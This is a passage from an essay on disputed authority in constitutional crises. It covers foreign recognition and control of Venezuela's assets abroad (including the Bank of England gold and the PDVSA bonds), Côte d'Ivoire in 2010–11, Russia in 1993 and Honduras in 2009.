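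Delay would have helped with the most extreme part of ruling 156. An official who treated the Constitutional Chamber as the legislature on 30 March would have lost the legal basis for doing so two days later, when the Tribunal announced the withdrawal of that part on its website. The Tribunal did not release the text of the withdrawal until 4 April.

Later in 2017 Maduro replaced the contempt doctrine with a more direct measure, a National Constituent Assembly. He convened it without the referendum that, according to Casal Hernández, the constitution required, and the Tribunal upheld the decision. Voters chose some members by district and others through social sectors, under rules that ensured a majority for the government. The opposition's 112 seats would have allowed it to seek a constituent assembly itself. In August the new body dismissed Ortega and took over legislative power. The National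 Assembly kept meeting, and in January 2019 its president, Juan Guaidó, claimed the presidency of the republic, so banks abroad had to decide who controlled Venezuela's gold.

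## Foreign recognition and control of a state's assets abroad

When Juan Guaidó claimed Venezuela's presidency in January 2019, Nicolás Maduro kept control of the ministries, the army and the central bank's offices in Caracas. But the state also owned gold in London, bank deposits in New York and an oil refiner in Texas. The bankers, company directors and judges who controlled this property answered to neither man.

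A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, and the bank still owes it after paying someone who has no authority to act for the customer. Suppose two people claim to be governor of the same central bank, and a New York bank pays $100 million to one of them. If a court later decides that the other was governor, the bank must pay again and try to recover the first $100 million from the person it paid, who has probably spent it. A custodian who hands gold bars to the wrong person is also liable for their value. Paying neither claimant usually costs less, so a cautious bank freezes the account.

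### Guaidó's claim

Maduro's new term was due to begin on 10 January 2019, after an election in May 2018 that the opposition and many foreign governments rejected as fraudulent. Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, relied on Article 233 of the constitution, which puts the Assembly's president in charge if the presidency becomes permanently vacant before an elected president takes office, and requires an election within thirty days. The Assembly argued that the 2018 election was invalid, so nobody could lawfully begin the new term. Guaidó took an oath on 23 January. The United States recognised him the same day, and Britain followed in February.

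His argument had two weak points. Article 233 lists the causes of a vacancy, such as death and resignation, and a fraudulent election is not among them. The election due within thirty days also did not take place, because the Assembly passed a Transition Statute that postponed it until Maduro left office. Maduro also had the support of the Supreme Tribunal. A banker abroad could not have settled the dispute by reading the constitution.

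### The American certificate

Congress had dealt with the bankers' problem in April 1941, when German occupation had left several European countries with a government in exile and another administration at home. Its solution is in *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits* of the Federal Reserve Act, the law that governs the American central bank.

The procedure applies when a Federal Reserve bank holds property for a foreign state or its central bank. The United States must recognise the state, which is easier than recognising a government, and nobody doubted that Venezuela was a state. A representative of that state whom the Secretary of State already accepts as accredited then tells the Secretary who has authority over the property. Finally, the Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank. If the bank then pays on that person's order, the payment is "conclusively presumed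 to be lawful", and the rival claimant cannot make the bank pay again, even by proving that he was the rightful governor.

A parallel paragraph protects insured commercial banks. If sanctions apply, the responsible agency must first notify the Secretary that it has granted or will grant a licence, and the certificate covers only the property in that notification.

Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, used the section on 25 January 2019 to certify Guaidó's authority over certain Venezuelan accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and insured banks. The banks therefore did not have to inquire into Article 233, and a clerk or payment program would have had to check only the certificate.

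The protection applies only in American courts, so a bank with a branch in Caracas might still have had to answer to Maduro's judges. It does not cover shares held through a chain of companies, which is how Venezuela owned the refiner Citgo. It frees the bank from liability but does not settle who was entitled to the money, so a later Venezuelan government could still pursue whoever received it.

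### Two boards and the gold in London

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. By 2020 that central bank had two boards, one appointed by Maduro and the other by Guaidó. Maduro's board asked for the gold and sued when the Bank did not release it, while Guaidó's board told the Bank to keep it. British law has no certificate like the one in section 25B, so the Bank left the two boards to settle the dispute in court.

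The High Court ruled for Guaidó's board in July 2020. The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in October because it thought Britain might regard Guaidó as president by right and still treat Maduro as president in fact. Britain had kept its embassy in Caracas and went on dealing with Maduro's officials.

In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected this distinction. Under what it called the "one voice" principle, the executive decides whom to recognise as a foreign head of state, and judges must treat its statement as conclusive. The Foreign Office had said it recognised Guaidó as interim president. Twenty Essex, a barristers' chambers, summarises the result as leaving Maduro with no recognised status as president "for any purpose". His board could not cite the embassy's everyday dealings as implied recognition when ministers had expressly withheld it.

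This still left open whether Guaidó had appointed his board lawfully. The National Archives' *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* includes, among the questions before the judges, whether an English court could examine the Transition Statute and Guaidó's decrees. The Supreme Court held that it could not, under the "act of state" doctrine, which keeps English judges from ruling on the validity of certain official acts by a foreign state.

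Maduro's board could still argue only that the Tribunal in Caracas had already annulled Guaidó's appointments. The UK Supreme Court held that the act of state doctrine does not cover judicial rulings. An English court that gave effect to the Tribunal's decisions would have been following Venezuelan judges without examining Guaidó's acts itself. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether to give effect to those decisions back to the Commercial Court, but warned that English courts refuse to recognise foreign judgments that conflict with public policy, which includes the one voice principle.

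In July 2022 the Commercial Court refused to recognise the judgments of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal on 30 June 2023 because giving effect to the judgments would have contradicted the British government's view of who was president (Deka Chambers, *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised*, 2023). The same reason would have applied even if the Venezuelan court had been fully independent.

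By then Guaidó was no longer interim president, because the 2015 Assembly had voted in December 2022 to remove him. The gold stayed in the vault despite his board's victory. Court papers valued it at about $1.95 billion in 2020, according to Fox News' *UK keeps billions in Venezuelan gold reserves frozen at Bank of England* (2026), while City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* put it at $4.8 billion in January 2026. The 31 tonnes of gold is almost exactly a million troy ounces, so the rise in the gold price accounts for most of the difference.

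### The 2020 bonds

Judges in New York had to decide a point of Venezuelan law on which the Assembly and the Tribunal disagreed. In October 2016 the state oil company, PDVSA, exchanged some of its bonds due in 2017 for new ones due in 2020. It had to offer security, so a subsidiary pledged 50.1% of the shares in Citgo's parent company, and an agent for the bondholders put the share certificate in a New York vault.

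Article 150 of the Venezuelan constitution requires the Assembly's approval for a "national public interest contract" with a company based abroad. The Assembly had not approved the exchange, and that September it had passed a resolution rejecting the pledge. PDVSA still paid what it owed until 2019. Guaidó then appointed a new PDVSA board, which American courts accepted. In October 2019 PDVSA defaulted and sued to have the bonds declared void.

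In the first five years, the parties mostly argued over which country's law applied. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, upheld the bonds under New York law in 2020. New York's highest court held in 2024 that Venezuelan law governs whether a Venezuelan company has validly issued a security, and the case returned to her. In September 2025, she upheld the bonds again in *Petróleos de Venezuela S.A. et al v. MUFG Union Bank N.A* (Failla, 2025), this time under Venezuelan law.

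She first had to decide whose account of that law to accept. Guaidó's PDVSA board cited the Assembly's resolutions, and the Assembly supported the board in a brief on behalf of the Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2025) said that the United States recognised the 2015 Assembly as Venezuela's government and that the Assembly's views deserved "respectful consideration", but took no position on the law itself. The bondholders' side relied on *Andrés Velásquez*, a 2002 decision in which the Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber held that a national public interest contract is one to which the Republic itself is a party. On this reading, PDVSA needed no approval because it is a separate company.

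Failla followed the Chamber because Article 335 of the constitution makes it the constitution's final interpreter. She therefore treated the Assembly as Venezuela's lawful government but took Venezuelan law from the court that had declared the Assembly's acts void. These positions are compatible, since a lawful government can be wrong about its own constitution. *Andrés Velásquez* was also easier to rely on because the Chamber had decided it more than a decade before the conflict began. If the bondholders had needed one of the Tribunal's 2016 rulings, such as the one holding that the central bank's loan did not require the Assembly's approval, Failla would have faced a much harder question about the court's independence.

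One of the Assembly side's experts was Allan Brewer-Carías, the jurist who had attacked the Tribunal's reversal of April 2017. He testified that *Andrés Velásquez* was not binding, although he had called it binding in publications from 2006 to 2019. He said the original phrase was a mistake he had made while fleeing persecution without his research assistants, and that he had not noticed it until 2020. Failla found this hard to believe, but she decided the point on the text of Article 335.

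She also held that the American recognition of 2019 was retroactive. The United States had recognised Maduro as president in 2016, but she treated the Assembly as Venezuela's sovereign from the start of its term. An investor who deals with the recognised government may therefore learn years later that someone else was sovereign at the time. This did not defeat the bondholders' claim, because the Assembly's resolutions had not clearly annulled the exchange, and because the Assembly could not in any case cancel a debt payable and secured in New York. A bank holding a section 25B certificate would have stronger protection, because its discharge is final.

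The federal appeals court in New York upheld Failla's ruling on 27 October 2026. Nearly $3 billion was at stake, according to *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds* (Simson, 2026).

### Recognition after Maduro's capture

American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. On 5 March the United States announced that it was normalising relations with Venezuela under her. A State Department official, Michael Kozak, then wrote a letter for a New York court recognising her as the "sole Head of State, able to take action on behalf of Venezuela". Kozak had also written the August 2025 letter recognising the 2015 Assembly. Venezuela held no election between the two letters, and in the second Kozak described recognition as a way to ease the transition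 to an elected government.

Two days after the government filed Kozak's letter, Shanmugam (2026), a lawyer for the bondholders' side, wrote to the appeals court in the bond case that the 2015 Assembly no longer spoke for Venezuela and that its brief deserved less weight, if any. José Cárdenas, a lobbyist for the PDVSA board that Guaidó's side had created, circulated Shanmugam's letter the same day and warned that handing Citgo to Rodríguez would harm American energy security and the democratic transition. His clients had an interest in saying so because they stood to lose control of the company's litigation.

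They soon lost much of it. The United States lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez on 1 April, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. lifts sanctions on Venezuela’s acting President Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) reports. Her government then replaced most of the lawyers who had represented Venezuela and PDVSA in American courts, according to Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026).

The right to instruct lawyers did not give Rodríguez control of the property. A Delaware judge had approved the sale of Citgo's parent to Amber Energy to pay Venezuela's creditors, and Rodríguez's lawyers argued against the sale on appeal in October 2026. Whatever the appeal judges decide, the sale cannot close without a licence from the Treasury's sanctions office, and Amber's settlement with the bondholders lapses if the sale has not closed by April 2027. Steptoe adds that the American government has repeatedly declined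 to tell the courts its view of the sale. In March it had also declined to say which lawyers could represent Venezuela's state-owned companies.

Courts also face the question of which government may represent a state when they decide whether to confirm a foreign arbitral award. An arbitral tribunal let Maduro's government represent Venezuela while the United States recognised Guaidó, and it awarded an oil and gas investor more than $108 million. Mealey's *Split Panel Affirms $108M Award Against Venezuela Despite Leadership Change* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the award's confirmation in June 2026, with one judge dissenting on the ground that the wrong government had appeared.

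Britain moved more slowly. On 5 January the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain would not recognise Venezuela's new leadership and wanted pressure for a transition to democracy. She also said that the Bank of England took its own decisions, but those decisions depended on recognition. Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026) describes Dinorah Figuera, who leads what remains of the 2015 Assembly, as still having recognised legal standing over the Venezuelan gold held at the Bank.

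By autumn the two Venezuelan sides were no longer competing for the gold at the Bank of England. After earthquakes on 24 June killed more than 6,500 people, Rodríguez's government and representatives of the 2015 Assembly agreed in August to seek the gold for the victims. In September, Britain and Venezuela announced that they would exchange ambassadors. In October the two Venezuelan sides agreed to send a delegation, with equal numbers from each, to ask Britain for the gold, according to Cadena 3's *Venezuela exige al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución de 31 toneladas*. But it was still in the vault on 28 October, when Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono y exige al Banco de Inglaterra devolver* (2026) reported that Rodríguez had demanded an end to "excuses".

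The Bank had some reason for caution, because after the 2021 judgment an English court might not accept the presence of ambassadors alone as proof of recognition. An express statement from the Foreign Office would be safer. A joint instruction from Rodríguez and the 2015 Assembly, with each giving up any claim against the Bank, could also remove most of the danger that the Bank would have to pay twice, without anyone having to decide who had been president in 2019.

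### Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–2011

In Côte d'Ivoire, the disputed account belonged to a government that still controlled the ministries in the capital and needed the money for its payroll. After the presidential run-off of 28 November 2010, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner. The Constitutional Council annulled votes in parts of the north, where he had strong support, and declared that the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, had won. The United Nations mission, which had a mandate to certify the election, supported Ouattara's victory. Both men took the oath of office on 4 December.

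Côte d'Ivoire shared a currency, the CFA franc, and a central bank based in Dakar, Senegal, with seven other West African states. In late December, ministers of the monetary union decided that only people appointed by Ouattara's government could sign for the Ivorian state's accounts.

Gbagbo's treasury kept getting money for a few weeks. The central bank's governor, Philippe-Henri Dacoury-Tabley, was an Ivorian close to Gbagbo, and critics accused him of not enforcing the decision. The union's heads of state forced him out in January 2011. Gbagbo responded by ordering his government to seize the bank's branches in Côte d'Ivoire, and his security forces occupied them.

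Control of the branches gave Gbagbo their buildings and whatever cash was in the vaults, but the central bank ran the accounts and payment systems from Dakar. It closed its Ivorian branches and cut them off from those systems. Commercial banks could no longer settle payments with one another in the usual way or get cash from the central bank. Several suspended business in February, and Gbagbo then took over two of the largest, both subsidiaries of French banks. Queues formed at cash machines, and paying civil servants became steadily harder.

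Unlike a printing works, a seized bank branch is of limited use without the ledger that other banks accept, and the people who controlled that ledger were outside the country, beyond the reach of Gbagbo's soldiers. The loss of money did not remove Gbagbo, and Ouattara's forces captured him in April 2011 after heavy fighting in which French and United Nations forces also intervened. The bank closures had meanwhile harmed ordinary depositors, including many who had voted for Ouattara.

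### Whose policy decides

Recognition makes the banker's choice certain because she has to ask only what her own government's policy is, not what another country's constitution requires. The two questions may have different answers. Kozak named different authorities for Venezuela in letters of August 2025 and March 2026, and the main event between them was an American military operation. The economist Francisco Rodríguez, quoted in Diario Las Américas' *Tribunal de apelaciones de EEUU confirma la validez de los bonos PDVSA*, notes that American courts will consider only whether Washington recognises the acting president's government, not doubts about its legitimacy.

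The recognising government may also stand to gain. Washington chose who may sign for Venezuela and then made an oil agreement with that person. The same economist says the agreement commits a fifth of Venezuela's oil resources. He thinks it is clearly a national public interest contract, so it would be subject to the constitutional rules that did not apply to PDVSA's bonds.

Defenders of the practice can answer that the alternatives are worse. A bank's lawyers have no better right than a foreign ministry to decide who won an election in Caracas, and they answer to shareholders. If each judge decided separately, one bank might have to pay Guaidó and another Maduro. As Caracas Chronicles observes, American courts and agencies cannot run their own foreign policy. This is a good reason for a New York banker to follow the certificate, but it gives Venezuelans no reason to accept the result, since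 they cannot vote out the officials who issued the certificate. The West African ministers had a somewhat better claim, because Côte d'Ivoire had joined the union whose rules they were applying.

Recognition also provides certainty only within the country that grants it. For much of 2026, Rodríguez could instruct Venezuela's lawyers in New York but could not obtain its gold in London. In 2019, a treasury official in Caracas could not have used American or British policy to decide whose orders to follow. She owed neither government obedience, and if she had cited their policies as her reason for refusing Maduro's order, his prosecutors could have called it treason.

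## Russia 1993: president against parliament

For two weeks in the autumn of 1993 Boris Yeltsin and Alexander Rutskoi both claimed to be president of Russia. Western governments backed Yeltsin throughout. A banker in New York would have followed his government's position, but the generals and police commanders in Moscow had to decide for themselves whose orders to carry out.

### The constitution and the referendum

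Russia was still using its 1978 constitution, written when it was a Soviet republic and much amended since. Supreme power belonged to the Congress of People's Deputies, which had about a thousand members, elected in March 1990. The Congress chose a smaller standing parliament, the Supreme Soviet. Under Article 104 the Congress could decide any question within Russia's jurisdiction. Riddle's *The Just and the Guilty*, an essay on the crisis, explains that the Congress could also dismiss the president, annul his decrees and elect the judges of the Constitutional Court, and that it alone could amend the constitution.

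Article 121-6 barred the president from using his powers to dissolve or suspend any lawfully elected body, and provided that if he did so, those powers ceased immediately. Gazier (2016), in *La Cour Constitutionnelle de La Fédération de Russie et Les Événements d'octobre*, notes that the article set out no procedure for applying this rule. Ordinary removal, under Article 121-10, required an initiative from parliament, an opinion from the Constitutional Court and the votes of two-thirds of all deputies in the Congress. The Congress had tried to remove Yeltsin in March 1993, after he announced a period of special presidential rule, but fell 72 votes short of the 689 it needed.

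Yeltsin answered constitutional objections by citing his support among voters. They had elected him in 1991, and a majority backed him and his policies in a referendum on 25 April 1993, on a turnout of 64%, according to Riddle's *Russia's Lost Guardian*. Most of those voting also wanted early parliamentary elections. Gazier gives their share as 63.7% of voters and 43.1% of the registered electorate, although 43.1% of the electorate on a 64% turnout would be about 67% of voters. The vote for early elections had no legal effect because the Constitutional Court had ruled beforehand that this question needed the support of half the registered electorate, since acting on it would mean amending the constitution.

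Yeltsin had a real grievance, since the voters wanted a new parliament and only the existing one could call early elections. But the deputies had won elections too, and nobody had asked the voters whether the president could dissolve the Congress.

### Decree 1400

Yeltsin announced Decree 1400 on television at eight in the evening on 21 September. It suspended the Congress and the Supreme Soviet, set elections for December, and provided for government by decree until the new parliament met. He said openly that the existing constitution offered no way out of the deadlock, which makes this a clear example of Levinson and Balkin's Type One crisis. The decree also proposed that the Constitutional Court hold no hearings until the new parliament began work.

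Their chairman, Valery Zorkin, convened the judges two hours later anyway. They held, by nine votes to four, that the decree violated the constitution and gave grounds for removing Yeltsin. Gazier reconstructs the meeting from an incomplete transcript that a Moscow newspaper published in 2003. The judges wore no robes, heard neither side and gave about ten lines of reasons.

Even the four dissenting judges conceded in their written opinions that the decree went beyond what the constitution formally allowed. Anatoly Kononov argued that extreme necessity had driven Yeltsin to act, and two others relied on the April vote. Tamara Morshchakova said that president and parliament were both violating the constitution, so the Court could not demand of one what it could not demand of the other. She proposed that the judges resign. The dissenters also argued that the Court could examine a president's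 individual acts on its own initiative, but not a general decree.

Neither group of judges was neutral. The dissenters were known as Yeltsin supporters, while Zorkin had criticised him repeatedly in the media. The majority had the better legal argument about the decree, but its members disagreed over what should follow from it. In a first vote, five judges wanted to cite both Article 121-6 and Article 121-10, and four more agreed with the finding but objected to using Article 121-6. The four gave way in a second vote. The Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation (1993) issued the decision as conclusion No. Z-2, signed by Zorkin and the Court's secretary, Yuri Rudkin, who had been one of the four.

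The court's wording did not settle whether Yeltsin was still president, the point that mattered most to officials. The judges found grounds for removing him under Article 121-10 "or" for holding him responsible under Article 121-6. He was still president until the Congress voted if Article 121-10 applied, but under Article 121-6 he had lost his powers when he issued the decree. A machine applying Article 121-6 literally would have stopped obeying him during the broadcast.

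The Supreme Soviet used Article 121-6 to declare Yeltsin's powers at an end, and Rutskoi, the vice-president, took the oath as acting president. The Congress met on 23 September and also voted to remove Yeltsin. Only 638 deputies reportedly attended, fewer than the 689 votes required to remove him in March. Unless the total number of deputies had fallen since then, the Congress could not have used Article 121-10 and had to rely on Article 121-6, which lacked a procedure.

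### The rival ministers

Rutskoi dismissed the ministers of defence, interior and security and appointed his own. Yeltsin's ministers stayed in their offices, so each ministry had two heads.

| Office | Yeltsin's side | Parliament's side | Who received orders from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Boris Yeltsin | Alexander Rutskoi | All ministries and the armed forces |
| Defence minister | Pavel Grachev | Vladislav Achalov | The army, including the Taman and Kantemir divisions near Moscow |
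| Interior minister | Viktor Yerin | Andrei Dunayev | The police, riot police and internal troops |
| Security minister | Nikolai Golushko | Viktor Barannikov | The domestic security service that had succeeded the KGB |

A police commander who accepted Article 121-6 had to treat Yerin's orders as a private citizen's once Rutskoi dismissed him, while one who accepted Decree 1400 had to ignore Dunayev. Yeltsin had also tried to suspend Rutskoi as vice-president on 1 September, so in Yeltsin's view Rutskoi had no office from which to succeed him.

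Most civil servants had an easier time. Parliament had confirmed the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, in December 1992, and Rutskoi did not sign a decree dismissing him until 2 October. Until then, an official paying pensions could follow Chernomyrdin's instructions without rejecting either president.

### Telephones, regional councils and the army

Yeltsin had the parliament building's telephones, electricity, heat and water cut off, as Hudson Institute's *When Russian Democracy Died* records. Rutskoi and hundreds of deputies were staying in the building, known as the White House. Disconnecting a customer was an ordinary job for the technicians, and they could do it without forming a view of Decree 1400. But it helped Yeltsin greatly, because Rutskoi could no longer easily reach the ministries he claimed to command. The government also controlled television, which carried very little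 of parliament's case.

Most regional councils opposed the decree, but their declarations did not move any police or troops in Moscow. Most regional governors, many of whom Yeltsin had appointed, supported him. Chelyabinsk had had two rival administrations since July, because Yeltsin refused to accept a governor whose election the Constitutional Court had confirmed.

Zorkin tried to use the regions' unease to reach a settlement. In meetings with their representatives he supported a "zero option", under which both sides would annul everything they had done since 21 September and hold early elections for president and parliament together. The Congress voted for simultaneous elections, but Yeltsin rejected them. Such elections offered another way out of the deadlock, which weakens Kononov's argument from necessity.

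Grachev publicly supported Yeltsin but said the army would stay out of the conflict. According to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), an American defence study by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the defence ministry's governing board of senior generals met on 22 September and reportedly resolved unanimously to stay completely neutral. In a survey of city residents three days later, 62% wanted the army kept out, as did 80% of the servicemen in the sample.

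The army's neutrality at first suited Yeltsin, who controlled the police, the television stations and the power supply and needed only to wait. It began to help parliament on the afternoon of Sunday 3 October, when the police lost control of the streets. Demonstrators broke through the police cordon around the White House, and Rutskoi urged them from a balcony to take the mayor's office and the Ostankino television centre. They captured the mayor's office and attacked the television centre, with armed men among them.

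### The night of 3–4 October

Yeltsin declared a state of emergency in Moscow and telephoned Grachev repeatedly. The main sources for their conversations, and for what followed at the defence ministry, are the two men's later accounts, and each had reasons to make the other look bad. Yeltsin's memoirs appeared in 1994, when he needed to explain why he had nearly lost. Grachev gave his version to interviewers many years later, and the National Security Archive (2018), an American research institute, published it as oral history.

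Yeltsin wrote that Grachev promised him troops, but that he later learned they had stopped outside the city. Grachev, in *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*, blamed the troops' slowness on their vehicles, which move in convoy at about 20 kilometres an hour. The two accounts are compatible, but the Institute for National Strategic Studies cites reports that some commanders in the Taman and Kantemir divisions moved only under protest.

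In the early hours of Monday, Yeltsin and Chernomyrdin went to the defence ministry. By Yeltsin's account, Chernomyrdin asked the generals for suggestions and nobody spoke. A captain from the presidential guard then presented a plan to attack the White House with ten tanks. *Regime Hung by Thread, Yeltsin Says of Revolt* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), a report on Yeltsin's memoirs, describes Grachev asking whether Yeltsin was specifically ordering him to use tanks in Moscow, and Chernomyrdin rebuking him for asking.

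Grachev recalled demanding a written order. He said that Yeltsin angrily promised him one but never sent it, and telephoned at about five o'clock to hint that a spoken order would have to do. (He dated the meeting to 3 October, but in his account Yeltsin mentions events of that evening, so he must have meant the 4th.) Yeltsin wrote that he had an aide prepare a written directive. The two men contradict each other about the document, but they agree that Grachev wanted explicit authority before he used force.

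Yeltsin's signature could not have made the order lawful. If he was still president, Grachev had to obey a spoken order as much as a written one, and if Article 121-6 had ended his powers, his signature had no legal force. A written order could, however, prove later who had made the decision. Grachev was probably thinking of a trial, perhaps one held by Rutskoi's government. If his account is right, he went ahead without the document, so the demand delayed him by a few hours at most.

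Yeltsin then met about thirty officers of Alpha and Vympel, the special forces units meant to enter the White House. He asked whether they would carry out the president's orders and, he wrote, got no answer. He asked whether they were refusing, and again nobody spoke. Both units stopped about 500 yards from the building, and Alpha moved only after a sniper killed one of its officers.

Alpha had also refused to storm the same building during the attempted coup of August 1991, when Yeltsin was inside it. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say* reports that he told Russian television that about twenty of the unit's commanders refused despite threats of execution. He praised them then. In 1993 the officers were similarly unwilling to storm it for him until the sniper fired, which suggests that they objected to attacking a parliament more than they preferred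 either president.

Tanks shelled the White House on Monday morning, and troops then entered it and arrested Rutskoi and the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Grachev credited a paratroop regiment and said nine of his men died. The prosecutor general's office listed 147 dead in the two days of fighting, 46 at Ostankino and 101 around the White House. The Moscow Times' *Black October Revisited (Photo Essay)* (2013) puts the death toll for the whole crisis at 187 or more. When Grachev's interviewers suggested that 200 to 400 people had died, he said nobody had counted.

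### Whether the legal text influenced anyone

Article 121-6 clearly barred the president from dissolving parliament, but Yeltsin did it anyway. He admitted in his memoirs that he had been "breaking the law", which he called a bad one. He also wrote that he decided to act after the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, made clear in July that Western leaders would tolerate it.

The generals do not seem to have relied on the clause either. Nobody in Yeltsin's or Grachev's account of the ministry meeting asks whether Yeltsin was still president. The Institute for National Strategic Studies gives other reasons for the generals' reluctance: they were unsure that Yeltsin would win, some of them sympathised with Rutskoi, and they did not know whether their soldiers would obey. If they had believed the Constitutional Court, they should have taken orders from Achalov, and neutrality was no more lawful on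 parliament's reading than on Yeltsin's.

A few officers went over to parliament. Grachev acknowledged at the time that about two dozen had joined the defenders individually, and that most servicemen who were also deputies refused orders to return to their units. A colonel near Podolsk set out with eighteen subordinates, and a deputy company commander from Noginsk set out with eighteen conscripts in a truck. The authorities detained both groups on the way. These men may have acted to defend the constitution, but they may just as well have acted out of dislike for Yeltsin, and the deputies among them were also defending their own seats.

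The law probably had more effect indirectly. The constitution made the vice-president Yeltsin's successor, so parliament had an acting president within hours and could give orders in his name. The Court's finding gave a cautious general a respectable reason to wait and made it riskier to obey an order to attack parliament. Grachev would have had less need for a document if Yeltsin's legal position had been secure.

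### The December constitution and the amnesty

Zorkin resigned as chairman of the Constitutional Court on 6 October. Yeltsin's chief of staff, Sergei Filatov, later said that he had been holding a decree abolishing the Court and could tear it up only if Zorkin resigned. On 7 October Yeltsin suspended the Court until Russia had a new constitution. The Los Angeles Times article *Yeltsin Shuts Down Russia's Highest Court* notes that he had no constitutional right to do this. The judges kept their posts but could not hear cases.

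On 12 December 58.4% of voters approved the new constitution, on a turnout of 54.4%. That was about 31% of the registered electorate. A larger share had voted for early parliamentary elections in April, but that had not been enough to force them. The constitution gave the president wide powers of decree and, in certain circumstances, the right to dissolve the lower house, the State Duma. It also let him propose the Constitutional Court's judges, whom the upper house then appointed. The Court resumed work in 1995, and Gazier finds that it has since been very cautious about anything involving the president.

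Voters elected the first Duma on 12 December 1993 and gave Yeltsin's opponents many of the seats. Prosecutors had charged Rutskoi and Khasbulatov with organising mass disorder, but on 23 February 1994 the Duma granted an amnesty to everyone involved in the events of September and October. Both men left prison without a trial, so no criminal court had to decide whether Rutskoi had been acting president when he gave his orders, or whether Grachev had needed Yeltsin's order in writing.

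## Honduras 2009: the military chief and the disputed poll

On 24 June 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Romeo Vásquez, for refusing to distribute the ballot boxes for a poll that a court had suspended. Four days later soldiers arrested Zelaya under a court warrant and flew him out of the country. Pavel Grachev had wanted a written order before he used force in Moscow in 1993. Vásquez had court orders supporting his refusal and the arrest, but none for flying Zelaya abroad.

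### The poll and the ban on a second term

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term. Article 374 prohibited amending this limit, and under Article 239 any official who proposed lifting it immediately lost his post. In November 2008 President Manuel Zelaya announced that he wanted voters to decide whether to convene a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. The general election of 29 November 2009 already required three ballot boxes, for president, Congress and mayors, and he wanted a fourth for this question. A poll in June would first ask people whether they wanted the fourth box. His opponents, who included many politicians from his own Liberal Party, suspected that he meant to use the assembly to remove the term limit.

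*Constitutional Law Issues*, a study by the US Law Library of Congress, describes the litigation over the poll. Zelaya ordered a "popular consultation" by decree on 23 March 2009. On 8 May the chief prosecutor challenged the decree in the Court of Administrative Litigation, which reviews acts of the executive. On 26 May Zelaya replaced it with a decree for a "public opinion survey" on the same question, to be held on 28 June. The next day the court suspended the consultation and all acts in support of it. On 29 May it added that the suspension covered any other act with the same purpose, including any question "designed to avoid obeying this ruling".

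That same day Zelaya ordered the national statistics institute to conduct the survey and the armed forces to provide logistical support. An appeal court unanimously rejected his appeal on 16 June. The administrative court notified him of its rulings three times and finally gave him five days to explain how he was complying, but received no answer.

Zelaya argued that the poll was a non-binding survey, not a plebiscite or referendum, so the rules on those votes did not apply. Those rules included a law Congress passed on 24 June that banned both within 180 days of a general election. The wording of the question gave him some support, because it asked only about installing a fourth ballot box in November and did not mention re-election. Voters would also have chosen his successor on the same day as they voted on the assembly. His opponents could reply that constituent assemblies tend to claim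 unlimited power, as Venezuela's did in 2017. Zelaya has always denied wrongdoing, and told the news agency AFP that he had never in his life violated any laws, according to The Tico Times' *Truth commission* (2011).

These were reasonable arguments for his appeal, but he lost it. Even if the original survey was harmless, the court had suspended it under any name, and a president who went ahead was disobeying the court. (The ban on re-election did not last. The Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set it aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017.)

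### Vásquez between the president and the courts

Honduran soldiers normally guard and transport election materials, so an order to look after ballot boxes would have been routine in another year. But the court had suspended all acts in support of the survey, and delivering the boxes was plainly one of them. *Honduras*, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' report on the coup, describes what happened that week.

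On Wednesday 24 June Vásquez refused the order and Zelaya dismissed him. The defence minister, Edmundo Orellana, resigned. A prosecutor asked the Supreme Court to protect Vásquez, and on Thursday it ordered the government to suspend the dismissal. The electoral tribunal declared the survey illegal that day. The tribunal and prosecutors seized the ballot materials and stored them on military premises. Zelaya went there with a crowd of supporters, took the materials back and put the police and his supporters in charge of them. On Friday he said publicly that he would not obey the Supreme Court's order on Vásquez.

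An honest officer in Vásquez's place could have been fairly confident on Thursday that he should refuse to distribute the ballot boxes. A court with jurisdiction over the president's decree had suspended the survey, and an appeal court had upheld the suspension, before the dispute over the general's job began. The judges had claimed no power for themselves, unlike Venezuela's Constitutional Chamber in 2017. Article 323 of the constitution says that no official, civil or military, has to carry out an illegal order. If a higher court later allowed the survey, Zelaya could still hold it before November, so a mistaken refusal would have delayed it by a few weeks.

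It was less clear whether Vásquez still commanded the armed forces. Article 280 lets the president remove the military chief freely, which suggests that Zelaya could dismiss him even for a bad reason. But within a day, the Supreme Court had suspended the dismissal at a prosecutor's request. The order was temporary, and an officer can obey such an order without being sure that it is right. Vásquez would have had good reason to use the command only for routine work until the judges heard the case. No public body yet disputed that Zelaya was president, so Vásquez did not have to choose between two presidents.

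By Friday, the administrative court had ordered the armed forces to seize the survey materials. The chief prosecutor had filed a complaint accusing Zelaya of treason and three other crimes, and the Supreme Court appointed one of its justices to handle the case. The justice issued a warrant to search Zelaya's home and arrest him. The Court gave the warrant to Vásquez, who held his position because of the Court's order the day before.

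### The flight to Costa Rica

Early on Sunday 28 June, soldiers stormed the presidential residence, took Zelaya in his pyjamas to an air base and put him on a military aircraft to Costa Rica. Other soldiers collected the ballot boxes.

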